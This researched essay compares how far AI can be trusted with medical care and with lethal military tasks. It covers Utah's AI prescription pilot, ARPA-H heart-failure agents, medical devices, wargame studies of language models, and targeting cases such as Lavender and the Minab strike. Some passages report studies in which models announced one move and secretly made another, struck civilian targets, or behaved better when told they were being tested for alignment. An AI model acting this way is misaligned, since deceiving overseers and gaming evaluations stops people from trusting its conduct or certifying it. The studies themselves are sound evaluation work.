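Under Utah's contract, Doctronic is fully responsible for running and monitoring the system, and anyone it harms can still sue the company. Doctronic must also cover any claims against the state's licensing division or the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that arise from Doctronic's work under the contract. The licensing division agreed not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, and not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on the AI system's renewals.

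A right to sue does not establish who was at fault. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, wrote that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. A court would have to decide what counts as careless for a chatbot, and might consider whether the doctor named on the prescription should have checked it. According to the state's slides, the pilot's terms have changed to make liability clearer.

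Doctors on the state's licensing board wanted the pilot stopped, and 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter in April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board had heard about the contract only after the state entered into it. The state replied the next day that a doctor was reviewing every refill during the first phase (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That addressed the worry about the pilot as it stood, but not about what comes after the first 250 patients. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello and others, 2026) is less critical of the idea itself, and describes the pilot as "a measured step" with meaningful safeguards.

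### Benefits that take years to appear

An outcome can also be missing because not enough time has passed to observe it. Pavelle says that not taking medicines leads to 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from the trouble of getting a prescription. If he is right, easier renewals could save many lives, but the benefit may take years to appear, since a tablet taken in 2026 may prevent a stroke that would have happened in 2030.

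Utah plans to measure the benefits in later phases of the pilot. In the spring it had only anecdotes, such as that patients liked using the service at any hour and in several languages. The lack of proven health benefits is therefore not evidence that the AI system makes mistakes or misunderstands people, because the benefits would be unproven at this stage even if every renewal had been perfect.

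### An agent for heart failure

The American project closest to the woman's care agent is ADVOCATE, run by the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a government funder of ambitious medical research. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE*, the aim is an AI agent that can adjust a heart patient's appointments, medicines, diet and exercise by itself, at any time of day. Unlike Doctronic's system, which may only continue a treatment that someone else chose, this agent would have to change the treatment to meet its maintenance goal of keeping the patient stable.

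ARPA-H chose the teams in September 2026 and has budgeted $62.7 million over four years. Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, will each build an agent for people with heart failure. Another team will build a supervisory AI system to watch the agents once they are in use, and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently. Like any second program, the supervisor will help only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the agents.

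Adjusting heart failure drugs is slow, repetitive work. A doctor has to introduce four main classes of drug and raise the doses over several months, checking blood pressure and kidney function at each step. In the company announcement *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026), Atman's co-founder Rahul Deo explains that a single wrong adjustment can send someone to the emergency department with kidney damage or an irregular heartbeat.

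Atman plans to have a language model talk to patients and read their records, while a separate program with more than 9,000 explicit clinical criteria decides on the drugs. Strictly speaking, that makes it an AI agent but not an LLM-based agent. Updoc's agent can similarly take an action only if it passes a set of rules written by clinicians. Both companies have chosen predictability over flexibility, which may be a good choice for heart failure alone. Penda's experience suggests what could go wrong, since its fixed rules could not keep up with the variety of patients in an ordinary clinic. The rules have to cover the woman's diabetes, her sore knee and her wish to avoid hospital, or the agent has to detect that they don't and call a doctor.

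There are no results yet. Duke University will lead a group of hospitals, clinics and researchers that will test the agents. The group includes five large health systems with many rural patients. Its technical lead, the cardiologist Manesh Patel, said in Duke University School of Medicine's *DCRI to Lead National Consortium to Advance Safe, Scalable AI* that AI was reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof". ARPA-H wants the teams to help settle how to evaluate such agents, connect them to other systems and pay for them. Liability is not on that list, although it will be harder to settle than in Utah, because an agent that raises a dose has done something no doctor ordered.

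### How fast is the gap closing?

There is a strong case that the gap between models' medical knowledge and the help they give patients is closing fast. The models that failed to help participants in Bean and colleagues' British experiment date from 2024. By mid-2025, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4.1 nano scored higher on HealthBench than GPT-4o, one of the three models in that experiment, at one twenty-fifth of the cost. Models have improved a great deal since then. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound.

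Better design could also prevent many of the failures of communication. In the British experiment, people decided what to tell the model and then chose between its suggestions, and they did both badly. Doctronic's system asks a fixed set of questions, so a patient doesn't need to know that her potassium level matters. Atman's is supposed to choose the questions most likely to be useful for each patient. An agent that is allowed to act, for example by renewing a prescription, also prevents many of the mistakes patients make in choosing, because they no longer have to pick the right answer out of two or three. In that respect, a care agent with more authority may be safer than a chatbot that only gives advice, provided that its decisions are good.

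The strongest argument for AI agents may be how poor existing care is. Atman's announcement reports that in major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible heart failure patients were on the target dose of at least three of the four main classes of drug. Of the 3,143 counties in the United States, 1,454 have no cardiologist. Some patients can't tolerate the full doses, but that can hardly explain a figure of 1%. An agent could make more mistakes than a good cardiologist and still provide better care than most of these patients get now. The premise that health care leaves little room for failure is therefore much weaker for patients who would otherwise see nobody than for those who have an attentive specialist.

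US state governments are acting as if they find this persuasive. Utah has signed another agreement, with the company Legion Health, and is considering about 40 new proposals for medical AI pilots. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

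The main reason for doubt is that better test scores have so far been a poor guide to how much a model helps real users. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether stronger models will help users more or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get out of it. Repeating their experiment with the models of late 2026 would answer that within a few months, for about the £2.25 per participant they paid in 2024. If people using a model now do much better than the control group, the failure of communication was mostly a defect of early chatbots. Otherwise, every agent that relies on patients to describe their own symptoms, including the one in Utah, has the same weakness.

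Better models will not shorten the wait for health outcomes, but heart failure is a good place to start because its patients go into hospital so often. Suppose that 20% of patients with ordinary care are admitted within a year, and that an agent cuts this to 16%. A trial would need about 1,450 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Duke's partners could probably find that many. Atman hopes to apply for permission to run a clinical trial after 12 months and to seek approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, within 24. There could therefore be evidence about one-year outcomes by the end of 2028, but not about a patient's fifth year with an agent before the 2030s.

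## Does lethality matter, or only narrowness?

The argument compares one drone strike with years of medical care. The strike is lethal, but it is also narrower than the care, so the comparison can't show which difference makes it easier to automate. Considering narrow tasks that heal and open-ended tasks that kill helps separate the effects of lethality and narrowness.

| | Narrow | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
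| **Lethal** | Landmines, drones that home in on a vehicle: machines act alone | Counterinsurgency, campaign planning, crisis decisions: people decide, with some help from software |
| **Healing** | Implanted defibrillators, automated insulin delivery, retinal screening: machines act alone | Years of care for several illnesses: people decide, with some help from software |

The level of automation differs much more between narrow and open-ended tasks than between killing and health care. Machines already do narrow tasks in both fields without a person approving each action, and people still run the open-ended tasks in both.

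### Treatment without a doctor's decision

An implanted defibrillator sits under the skin of the chest, with a wire running into the heart. It is meant to stop rhythms in which the heart's lower chambers race or quiver and no longer pump enough blood. The patient can pass out within seconds and die within minutes, so a doctor has no time to approve a shock.

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* (Fleeman and Aleong, 2019) describes how the device picks out these rhythms. It measures the time between heartbeats and does nothing until the heart rate has passed a set limit for a set number of beats. It then has to rule out fast rhythms that don't need a shock. Exercise speeds the heart up gradually, whereas a dangerous rhythm usually starts suddenly. Atrial fibrillation, a common disorder of the upper chambers, makes the beat irregular. Many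 devices also compare the electrical signal of each beat with a stored sample of the patient's normal one. Medtronic's version withholds treatment if at least three of the last eight beats match. Otherwise it delivers a burst of rapid pacing or a shock.

Defibrillators can save lives. *Efficacy of an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator in patients with diabetes and heart failure* re-analyses a trial in which doctors randomly assigned 2,521 people with heart failure to a defibrillator, a drug or a placebo. The Inter-American Society of Cardiology and the Latin-American Heart Rhythm Society say the defibrillators reduced deaths by 23%. The devices are also common. In *Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Benefit*, Curtis, Auricchio and colleagues (2025) studied 237,627 people with a first defibrillator from Medtronic alone, and estimated that 33% received a necessary shock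 within ten years.

Fleeman and Aleong cite a rate of unnecessary shocks of 6.4% of patients a year across 16 trials, and 1.9% in a trial of newer software. Since a heart beats about 37 million times a year, the lower figure means about one wrongly shocked patient for every two billion beats. But dangerous rhythms are rare too. Curtis and colleagues' estimate implies that roughly 4% of patients a year have a first shock they need. If another 2% have one they don't need, about a third of the patients who get a shock get a wrong one. This fraction is rough because the two figures come from different groups of patients. The Patriot had the same problem because enemies were rare.

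Doctors accept this because a wrong shock is painful and can be traumatic, but patients usually survive it, while a missed one can easily be fatal. Patients who have had a wrong shock do die at a higher rate, though Fleeman and Aleong think it unclear whether the shock or the underlying heart disease is the cause. So the premise that health care leaves little room for failure is too simple, since defibrillators give wrong shocks fairly often and people are still glad to have them.

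Success at the narrow task can also do little for a patient's overall health. *Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at Transient Risk of Sudden Cardiac Death* describes a trial in 1,116 people whose heart failure did not come from blocked arteries. Defibrillators cut sudden cardiac deaths from 8.2% to 4.3%, but deaths from all causes fell only from 23.4% to 21.6%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most deaths had causes that a shock can't treat.

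The need for the device may be shrinking as well. *Contemporary trends and outcomes in European ICD recipients* (Papa, Chianese and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at two hospitals. Among those who got a defibrillator in 2002–05, 35.7% needed it to act within five years, compared with 20.2% of those who got one in 2014–17. Likely reasons include better drugs, healthier patients and more cautious device settings. A trial in Europe and Israel is now testing whether some heart attack survivors on modern drugs need a defibrillator at all (*Economic evaluation protocol for the PRevention Of sudden cardiac death*). Deciding who should get a defibrillator is part of the open-ended job, and the device can't help with that decision.

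Automated insulin delivery works more continuously. A program takes readings from a glucose sensor, works out how much insulin the patient needs, and makes a pump deliver it. In ten randomised trials with 786 adults, pooled in *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), the automated systems kept glucose in the normal range for an extra 22% of the day, or more than five hours. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* includes a 13-week trial in 102 children under six, in which time in range rose from 57% to 69% with the system and barely changed without it.

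Many of these systems are hybrids that still rely on the patient to announce meals. A fully automated one also did well in a small trial of 26 people with type 2 diabetes who needed dialysis. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports that their blood sugar was in the target range 52.8% of the time with the system and 37.7% with ordinary insulin treatment. One patient had a severe episode of low blood sugar during the automated period, but the program wasn't running at the time.

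Both devices pursue maintenance goals, which never end, so endlessness alone doesn't put a task beyond a machine. In each case the machine can measure one variable and has an action that reliably changes it, and faults in this control loop show up quickly. The woman with diabetes and heart failure could leave much of the control of her blood sugar to such a pump, but nobody has an equivalent sensor and pump for her health as a whole.

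Retinal screening differs because the task ends with each patient. Diabetes can damage the back of the eye without symptoms until the patient starts to lose sight. IDx-DR is a system that examines photographs of the eye and reports whether the patient needs a specialist. In the *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ordinary clinics. The system detected 87.2% of the 198 people with more than mild disease, missing about 25, and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest, with about 59 false alarms.

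The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018. It was the first AI system the FDA had authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. In a later randomised trial described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%.

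The 87.2% falls between the 80% and 90% that Stuart Russell gave for a useful weapon. A medical regulator therefore accepted about the same reliability that he expects armies to accept, and for the similar reason that people can make up for the failures. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye doctor, and a patient whose disease the system misses can be screened again the next year.

### Language models in command

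Counterinsurgency is probably the clearest example of an open-ended lethal task. An army trying to keep a province secure has to find fighters who live among civilians, and it needs those civilians on its side. Killing one fighter may bring his brothers into the war. A quiet month could mean that the army is winning or that the insurgents are waiting for the harvest. The job has most of the difficulties of managing a chronic illness, and the army also faces an enemy who is trying to make it fail. Nobody seems to have published a test of an AI agent running a counterinsurgency campaign.

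Automation of campaign planning has got further. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft to build software that drafts operational plans and tests them in simulated wars. People are supposed to supervise it. Drinkall put three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1) in charge of imaginary countries to find out what such models might recommend in this role.

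Each simulation had six countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, each country could take three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from messages to air strikes. Five of these actions were strikes on plainly civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Each model ran 30 simulations. Gemini attacked at least one civilian target in about a sixth of them, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in two-thirds. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian targets or dual-use ones, such as bridges and power stations, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

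These results are much better than chance. If the countries used all their actions, a simulation contained 252 of them, and random choices would have produced 42 strikes on civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47, or about 1.4% of its actions. But a war involves so many decisions that a model that usually avoids hospitals will still hit one eventually. The care agent's rare errors add up in the same way. Drinkall acknowledges that a list on which half the options were strikes may have encouraged violence, and he had no human players for comparison.

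In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises, two models at a time. Each model acted as the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn, it assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and announced a move. It then privately chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and the simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more violent one to represent an accident.

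In the games, Claude built a reputation for keeping its word in small matters, then did more than it had announced once the stakes were nuclear. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini deliberately chose it and twice by accident.

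GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back, and won six of eight when there was one. Payne thinks the deadline itself made GPT-5.2 more aggressive, but he can't fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario. It's also unclear what counts as playing well, because a model could win by taking territory or knocking out its opponent even after using nuclear weapons, and few real governments would call that a success. Defibrillator designers don't have this difficulty, because everyone agrees that the heart should go back to beating normally.

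An army would struggle to test models against a list of right answers, because experts don't agree on what those answers are. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, with no answer marked as correct, and gave variations of them to eight models, five times each. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers, but threatened to much more often.

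If a hospital's model gave five different answers to the same question, the hospital could check them against guidelines or see how patients fared. An army can't do either for a nuclear crisis, because there have been few of them and nobody can rerun them. It could take the majority answer from many runs, which would be more consistent but not necessarily better.

The models' answers also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, varying the chance of victory, public support and three kinds of cost. The average rating fell from 20.7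 to 7.3 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model became less willing.

The extra sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models. Without the sentence, it was the chance of victory for 17 of the 20 models, whereas with it, it was civilian casualties for 12. Few real tests would tell a model so bluntly that it is being tested, but the finding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a model for command, since good behaviour in a test may be partly a response to being tested. The 20 models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so old technology doesn't explain the finding.

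All these experiments used general-purpose models and short, artificial scenarios, and a model trained for military planning might do better. But the evidence for open-ended medical agents is stronger. Google's AMIE did at least as well as doctors over three simulated visits, by standards most doctors would recognise. Among open-ended tasks, then, medical ones may be easier to automate than military ones.

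### A landmine and a defibrillator

If a lethal device and a non-lethal one are equally narrow, lethality has to account for any remaining difference between them. A pressure-triggered landmine and a defibrillator are a good pair to compare because each waits for months or years, measures something simple, and acts without a human decision when the measurement passes a limit.

A land mine is far easier to build than an implantable defibrillator. Soldiers were burying pressure-triggered mines during the American Civil War, more than a century before surgeons first implanted a defibrillator in a person, in 1980. Part of the delay came from having to make the defibrillator small, long-lasting and safe inside the body. But a defibrillator also has to distinguish a dangerous heart rhythm from the fast heartbeat of exercise, while a mine explodes whether a soldier or a farmer steps on it. A mine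 that distinguished between them would need sensors and software at least as good as a defibrillator's, and probably better, because a defibrillator can use a stored sample of its patient's heartbeat and a mine has no such sample of its victim. Much of the mine's simplicity therefore comes from the fact that the people who use it don't care whom it kills.

Killing and healing can be even closer together in drug discovery. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes how researchers at a small company took an AI model they used to look for medicines and had it predict toxic molecules instead, as an exercise for a conference on the security risks of new technology. Within hours the model had produced thousands of candidates. The researchers didn't make or test any of them.

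The model did much the same work in both cases, so lethality seems to have made little difference at this stage. It matters later, because a poison has fewer requirements to meet than a medicine. A medicine has to help people without harming them, over years and alongside their other drugs, and most candidates fail. But making a weapon would take much more than a list of predictions, and because nobody tested the molecules, the study can't show how many of the predictions were right.

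At least two differences between killing and healing survive the comparison. One is that death is irreversible, which helps the attacker. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a mine and a defibrillator each work nine times in ten. If a vehicle has to cross three such mines, the chance that at least one destroys it is:

1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, or 99.9%

If a patient has three dangerous episodes, the chance that the defibrillator stops all of them is:

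0.9³ = 0.729, or about 73%

The two devices are equally reliable, but the destruction of a vehicle is permanent, while a patient who survives one episode can have another next month. That permanence is not an advantage, though, when a mine kills a farmer ten years after the war.

The other difference is that a weapon doesn't need its target's cooperation. An implanted defibrillator works on someone who is unconscious, but the patient first has to agree to surgery. People with an insulin pump have to keep it supplied and wear the sensor. Screening achieves nothing for a patient who never goes to the specialist. A mine doesn't depend on anyone's consent, but once the enemy finds out where it is, they can send engineers to dig it up. Patients may miss appointments, but they don't try to defeat their treatment in this way.

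## Is killing still a narrow task when it must be lawful?

A landmine is simple largely because it explodes under anyone who steps on it. The laws of war forbid attackers to kill so indiscriminately. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the three main rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts versions of all three as binding.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight.
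- Proportionality in attack: an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain.
- Precautions: attackers must do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack if it turns out to break either of the other rules.

### An armed man near a clinic

Suppose a drone with no link to an operator is searching a village for enemy fighters. A man comes out of a house with a rifle in one hand and raises the other. There is a clinic 30 metres behind him.

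| Question | What the camera can contribute | What else the machine would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Is he armed? | Most of the answer | Whether the rifle is real |
| Is he a fighter? | A uniform, if he wears one | Who else carries guns in this village |
| Is he surrendering? | His posture and what he does with the rifle | What he intends |
| Is the building a clinic? | A red cross on the roof, if it has one | Whether it has moved, opened or closed recently |
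| How many civilians could a strike harm? | The people outdoors | How many are inside |
| What would his death achieve? | Almost nothing | The commander's plan and the enemy's |
| Is there a less harmful way? | Whether he is walking away from the clinic | Which other weapons and soldiers are nearby |

The camera is most useful for distinction. Developers already test AI systems on tasks like recognising a rifle, as Stuart Russell told the UK Parliament hearing. But police officers, guards and farmers also carry rifles in many war zones, so the man with the rifle may not be a fighter. His raised hand could be a surrender or a wave to a friend.

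*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) points out that actions are harder for software to recognise than objects. The same action looks different depending on the person and the camera angle, different actions can look alike, and there is too little video of real violence to train on. Some of the paper's evidence is several years old, and newer models are probably much better at describing what the man is doing. But even a perfect description of his movements might not show whether he means to give up.

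Proportionality requires an estimate of the harm, an estimate of the gain and a comparison between them. Armies already have programs that estimate blast damage. If the clinic holds 12 people and a strike has a 5% chance of killing each of them, the expected number of deaths is:

12 × 0.05 = 0.6

The camera can't see through the clinic's roof, so the figure of 12 has to come from another source. The military gain is even harder to estimate. If the man is deserting, killing him achieves almost nothing, but if he is about to direct artillery fire at a platoon, it could save 30 soldiers. He might look the same on the drone's camera in both cases. No treaty states how much military gain justifies 0.6 expected deaths.

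This explains why Russell thought proportionality would be hard even to test for. Testers can score a program that labels rifles because they know which pictures contain rifles, but they have no agreed answer in the clinic case. He also thought it would be hard to test for military necessity, the requirement that an attack serve a legitimate military purpose and use no more force than that purpose needs.

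An LLM-based agent could take in much of what the camera misses, such as patrol reports, the commander's plan and a list of clinics. But that information has to reach the weapon, and a drone that has lost its radio link to jamming can't receive word that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. If the link is good enough to keep the drone's information up to date, it is often good enough for a person to look at the man and decide whether to attack.

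Waiting may be the drone's best precaution. If it circles for a minute, the man may put down his rifle or fire it at someone, which would remove much of the doubt. But the law requires every "feasible" precaution, and whether waiting is feasible depends on the drone's battery, the danger to nearby soldiers and whether anyone else can check. Helen Durham and Kobi Leins argue in the Lieber Institute's *Life, Love & Lethality* (2023) that attackers must think deeply about context to apply such rules, while automated systems rely on historical data and so always reflect the past. That is a fair criticism of the drone's map, which won't show a clinic that opened last week, but it is too sweeping for a drone with a live camera.

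Russell also thought governments had barely begun to set standards for testing. The United States announced a declaration on the responsible use of such weapons in February 2023. He said almost all of its requirements "apply equally well to the manufacture and sale of sandwiches". He suggested that NATO countries write common standards with help from AI experts and people who have had to make these decisions in war.

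### Turtles, rifles and false surrenders

Nobody in the village has tried to trick the drone so far, but a real enemy would, perhaps with an adversarial object, which is designed to fool a recognition program. Russell told the Lords about a small plastic turtle whose faint surface markings made software classify it as a rifle. Researchers have also altered a 60-mile-an-hour sign so that software read it as a stop sign. People barely notice such changes, so an officer who watched the drone's video afterwards might not know why it attacked.

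Decoys, such as inflatable tanks, can fool both people and software, but they mostly make the attacker waste a weapon. Adversarial markings can be worse for civilians because they can make software treat a harmless object as a target.

Either trick makes a narrow task wider. Recognising tanks is narrow as long as the designers can list what the camera will see. Once an enemy can study the weapon and respond to it, they can't complete that list in advance, and the task becomes open-ended. Wood and colleagues describe a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose maker trained its software on more than 800,000 images. They calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film and question whether that is enough. The comparison is a little unfair, since neighbouring frames of a film are almost identical and training images needn't be. But even eight million images would not include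 a trick the enemy invented after the training.

The enemy can also exploit the law. Suppose an army programs its drones to spare anyone with both hands up. Enemy fighters could cross a road with their hands up and pick up their rifles on the other side. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but it might work. The army could respond by tightening the rule, for example by requiring empty hands and kneeling, until a wounded man who really wanted to surrender could no longer meet it. Human soldiers face the same trick and respond to it in different ways, but drones with the same software would probably all respond alike.

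### What Lavender's 10% meant

Lavender, the Israeli database that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants, is the best-known attempt to automate part of distinction. Its reported error rate of about 10% comes from an April 2024 article in the Israeli magazine +972 by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that early in the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred randomly chosen people whom Lavender had flagged and found that about 90% had links to Hamas. They said the army then approved the system for wide use.

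So the 10% is the share of flagged people who should not have been on the list. Abraham reported that Lavender flagged up to 37,000 people. If the rate in the sample held for all of them, the number of people on the list by mistake was:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

Those 3,700 would be about 0.16% of Gaza's other residents, who numbered nearly 2.3 million. A report could therefore describe the same performance as a 10% error rate or a 0.16% false alarm rate. The 10% figure is more relevant to distinction because it is the chance that a strike on someone from the list is aimed at the wrong person.

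Even a correct match may not have been a lawful target. The staff checked for links to Hamas, but Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and working in one of its ministries doesn't make someone a combatant. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives because they communicated in similar patterns to militants. They also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

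The 10% doesn't include bystanders. According to two of the officers, in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. If the limit was 15, then 100 strikes could target ten wrong people and kill as many as 1,500 bystanders, though the real average per strike may have been much lower. A target list with no mistakes would not have lowered that maximum, because people had set the limit.

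The Israeli army disputes this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that the database only helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and that it assessed the expected civilian harm separately for each strike. Neither the sample behind the 10% figure nor the method of checking it is public, so nobody outside the army can confirm the figure. Israel has similarly defended Gospel, a related system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel compared Gospel to a glorified Excel sheet and said a person must approve every attack.

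### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but only the United States fired Tomahawks in that war. In May the head of US Central Command conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

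The missiles seem to have worked perfectly, because they hit the building that planners had chosen. The planners had chosen a school. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review described the causes to Bloomberg, and Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises their account:

- American databases had listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility for years. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base next door, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.
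- An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them, but in a system that had no connection to the main database for targeting.
- Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven. They expected it to flag out-of-date records, though it isn't clear why they thought it would. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.
- The fast pace of the opening attack left less time for checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site before the launch.

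These are mostly failures of precaution. Keeping a target list accurate is a maintenance goal, because a record that was true when it was entered can become false when someone builds a wall. The Minab record had apparently been wrong for about nine years. This part of lawful targeting looks a lot like managing a chronic illness, because somebody has to keep checking for changes long after the diagnosis.

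It needn't have been very expensive. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Suppose that checking one site against public maps and recent satellite images takes ten minutes. Checking 1,000 sites would then take:

1,000 × 10 ÷ 60 = 167 hours

Twenty-one people could do that in an eight-hour day, but the Pentagon had fewer than 20 people working to prevent civilian harm across all its forces.

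How much AI contributed to the strike is disputed. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agree. If reviewers had only old information and nobody compared new satellite images with earlier ones, they had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, names the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems as the two central failures. In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

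Most of this is compatible with the officials' account, since software can contribute to a mistake without malfunctioning. According to Lawfare, bad data probably led to the strike, and AI allows such errors to spread at unprecedented speed and scale. That seems right, although the record was wrong long before anyone put it into Maven, and a slower process might have missed the error too. Work on target lists that used to take staff hours now took minutes, and some of them assumed that the software was running checks that nobody was doing. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has reportedly caught some already, which suggests that software can do part of the work of precaution if somebody asks for it.

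The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this, but it hasn't published them. Officials told Bloomberg that by September the report had been nearly complete for months. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that in October senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to the Republicans' defeats in those elections, O'Connor reports.

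The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission judged that the US was reckless, not just negligent, in failing to update the database and confirm that the building was military, because the US knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Human Rights Watch (2026) had already said in March that the US appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions. US officials have said that their operations follow the law of armed conflict. The case matters for automation because it rests on what people failed to check, and a more accurate missile would still have hit the school.

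### Could machines obey the law better than people?

Armed forces could use autonomous weapons only where there are few civilians, and to some extent they have done so for decades. The American CAPTOR mine sat on the seabed and released a torpedo when it detected an enemy submarine. Civilians don't travel in military submarines, so choosing that type of target settled most of the question of distinction. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is even less of a problem, because missiles don't carry people.

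This is a good reply, but merchant ships and airliners also use the sea and the sky, and Patriot missiles killed three allied airmen in 2003. People can also give a weapon the wrong target at sea. Torpey reports that a chatbot falsely told an American special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has made the bolder argument that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than people, wherever they fight. In a 2023 article in the Harvard National Security Journal, he concluded that, for obeying the law, "humans are the problem, not the solution", because biases distort soldiers' judgement and training does little to remove them. The biases he listed include overconfidence and a tendency to notice only the evidence that confirms what they already believe.

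Plenty of evidence supports the part of his argument about humans. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew, in a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported that it was diving towards them. The New York Times later obtained the Pentagon's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from the air war in the Middle East that began in 2014, which describe deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. In one case, an object in the video was "a person of small stature", meaning a child, who died in the strike.

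A machine would also have an advantage with the man near the clinic. A frightened soldier might have one second to decide whether the man is about to shoot him. A drone doesn't need to defend itself, so its software could wait for clearer evidence, risking only the drone. But an army would have to program it to wait, and small attack drones have little battery power to spare for waiting.

Schwarz and Renic replied to Heller in a 2025 article. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. They accept that soldiers are flawed, but object that Heller compares real people with an ideal machine. He had written that identifying combatants and recognising surrender "involve little more than object recognition", and had supported his confidence in the technology with two company figures. One was an accuracy of 94.78% in recognising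 objects. The other, nearly 95%, came from a promotional video for a scanner that looks for concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Neither figure is good evidence of how the technology would perform in a village at war, where people carry weapons openly and judging what they intend to do with them is harder than spotting the weapons.

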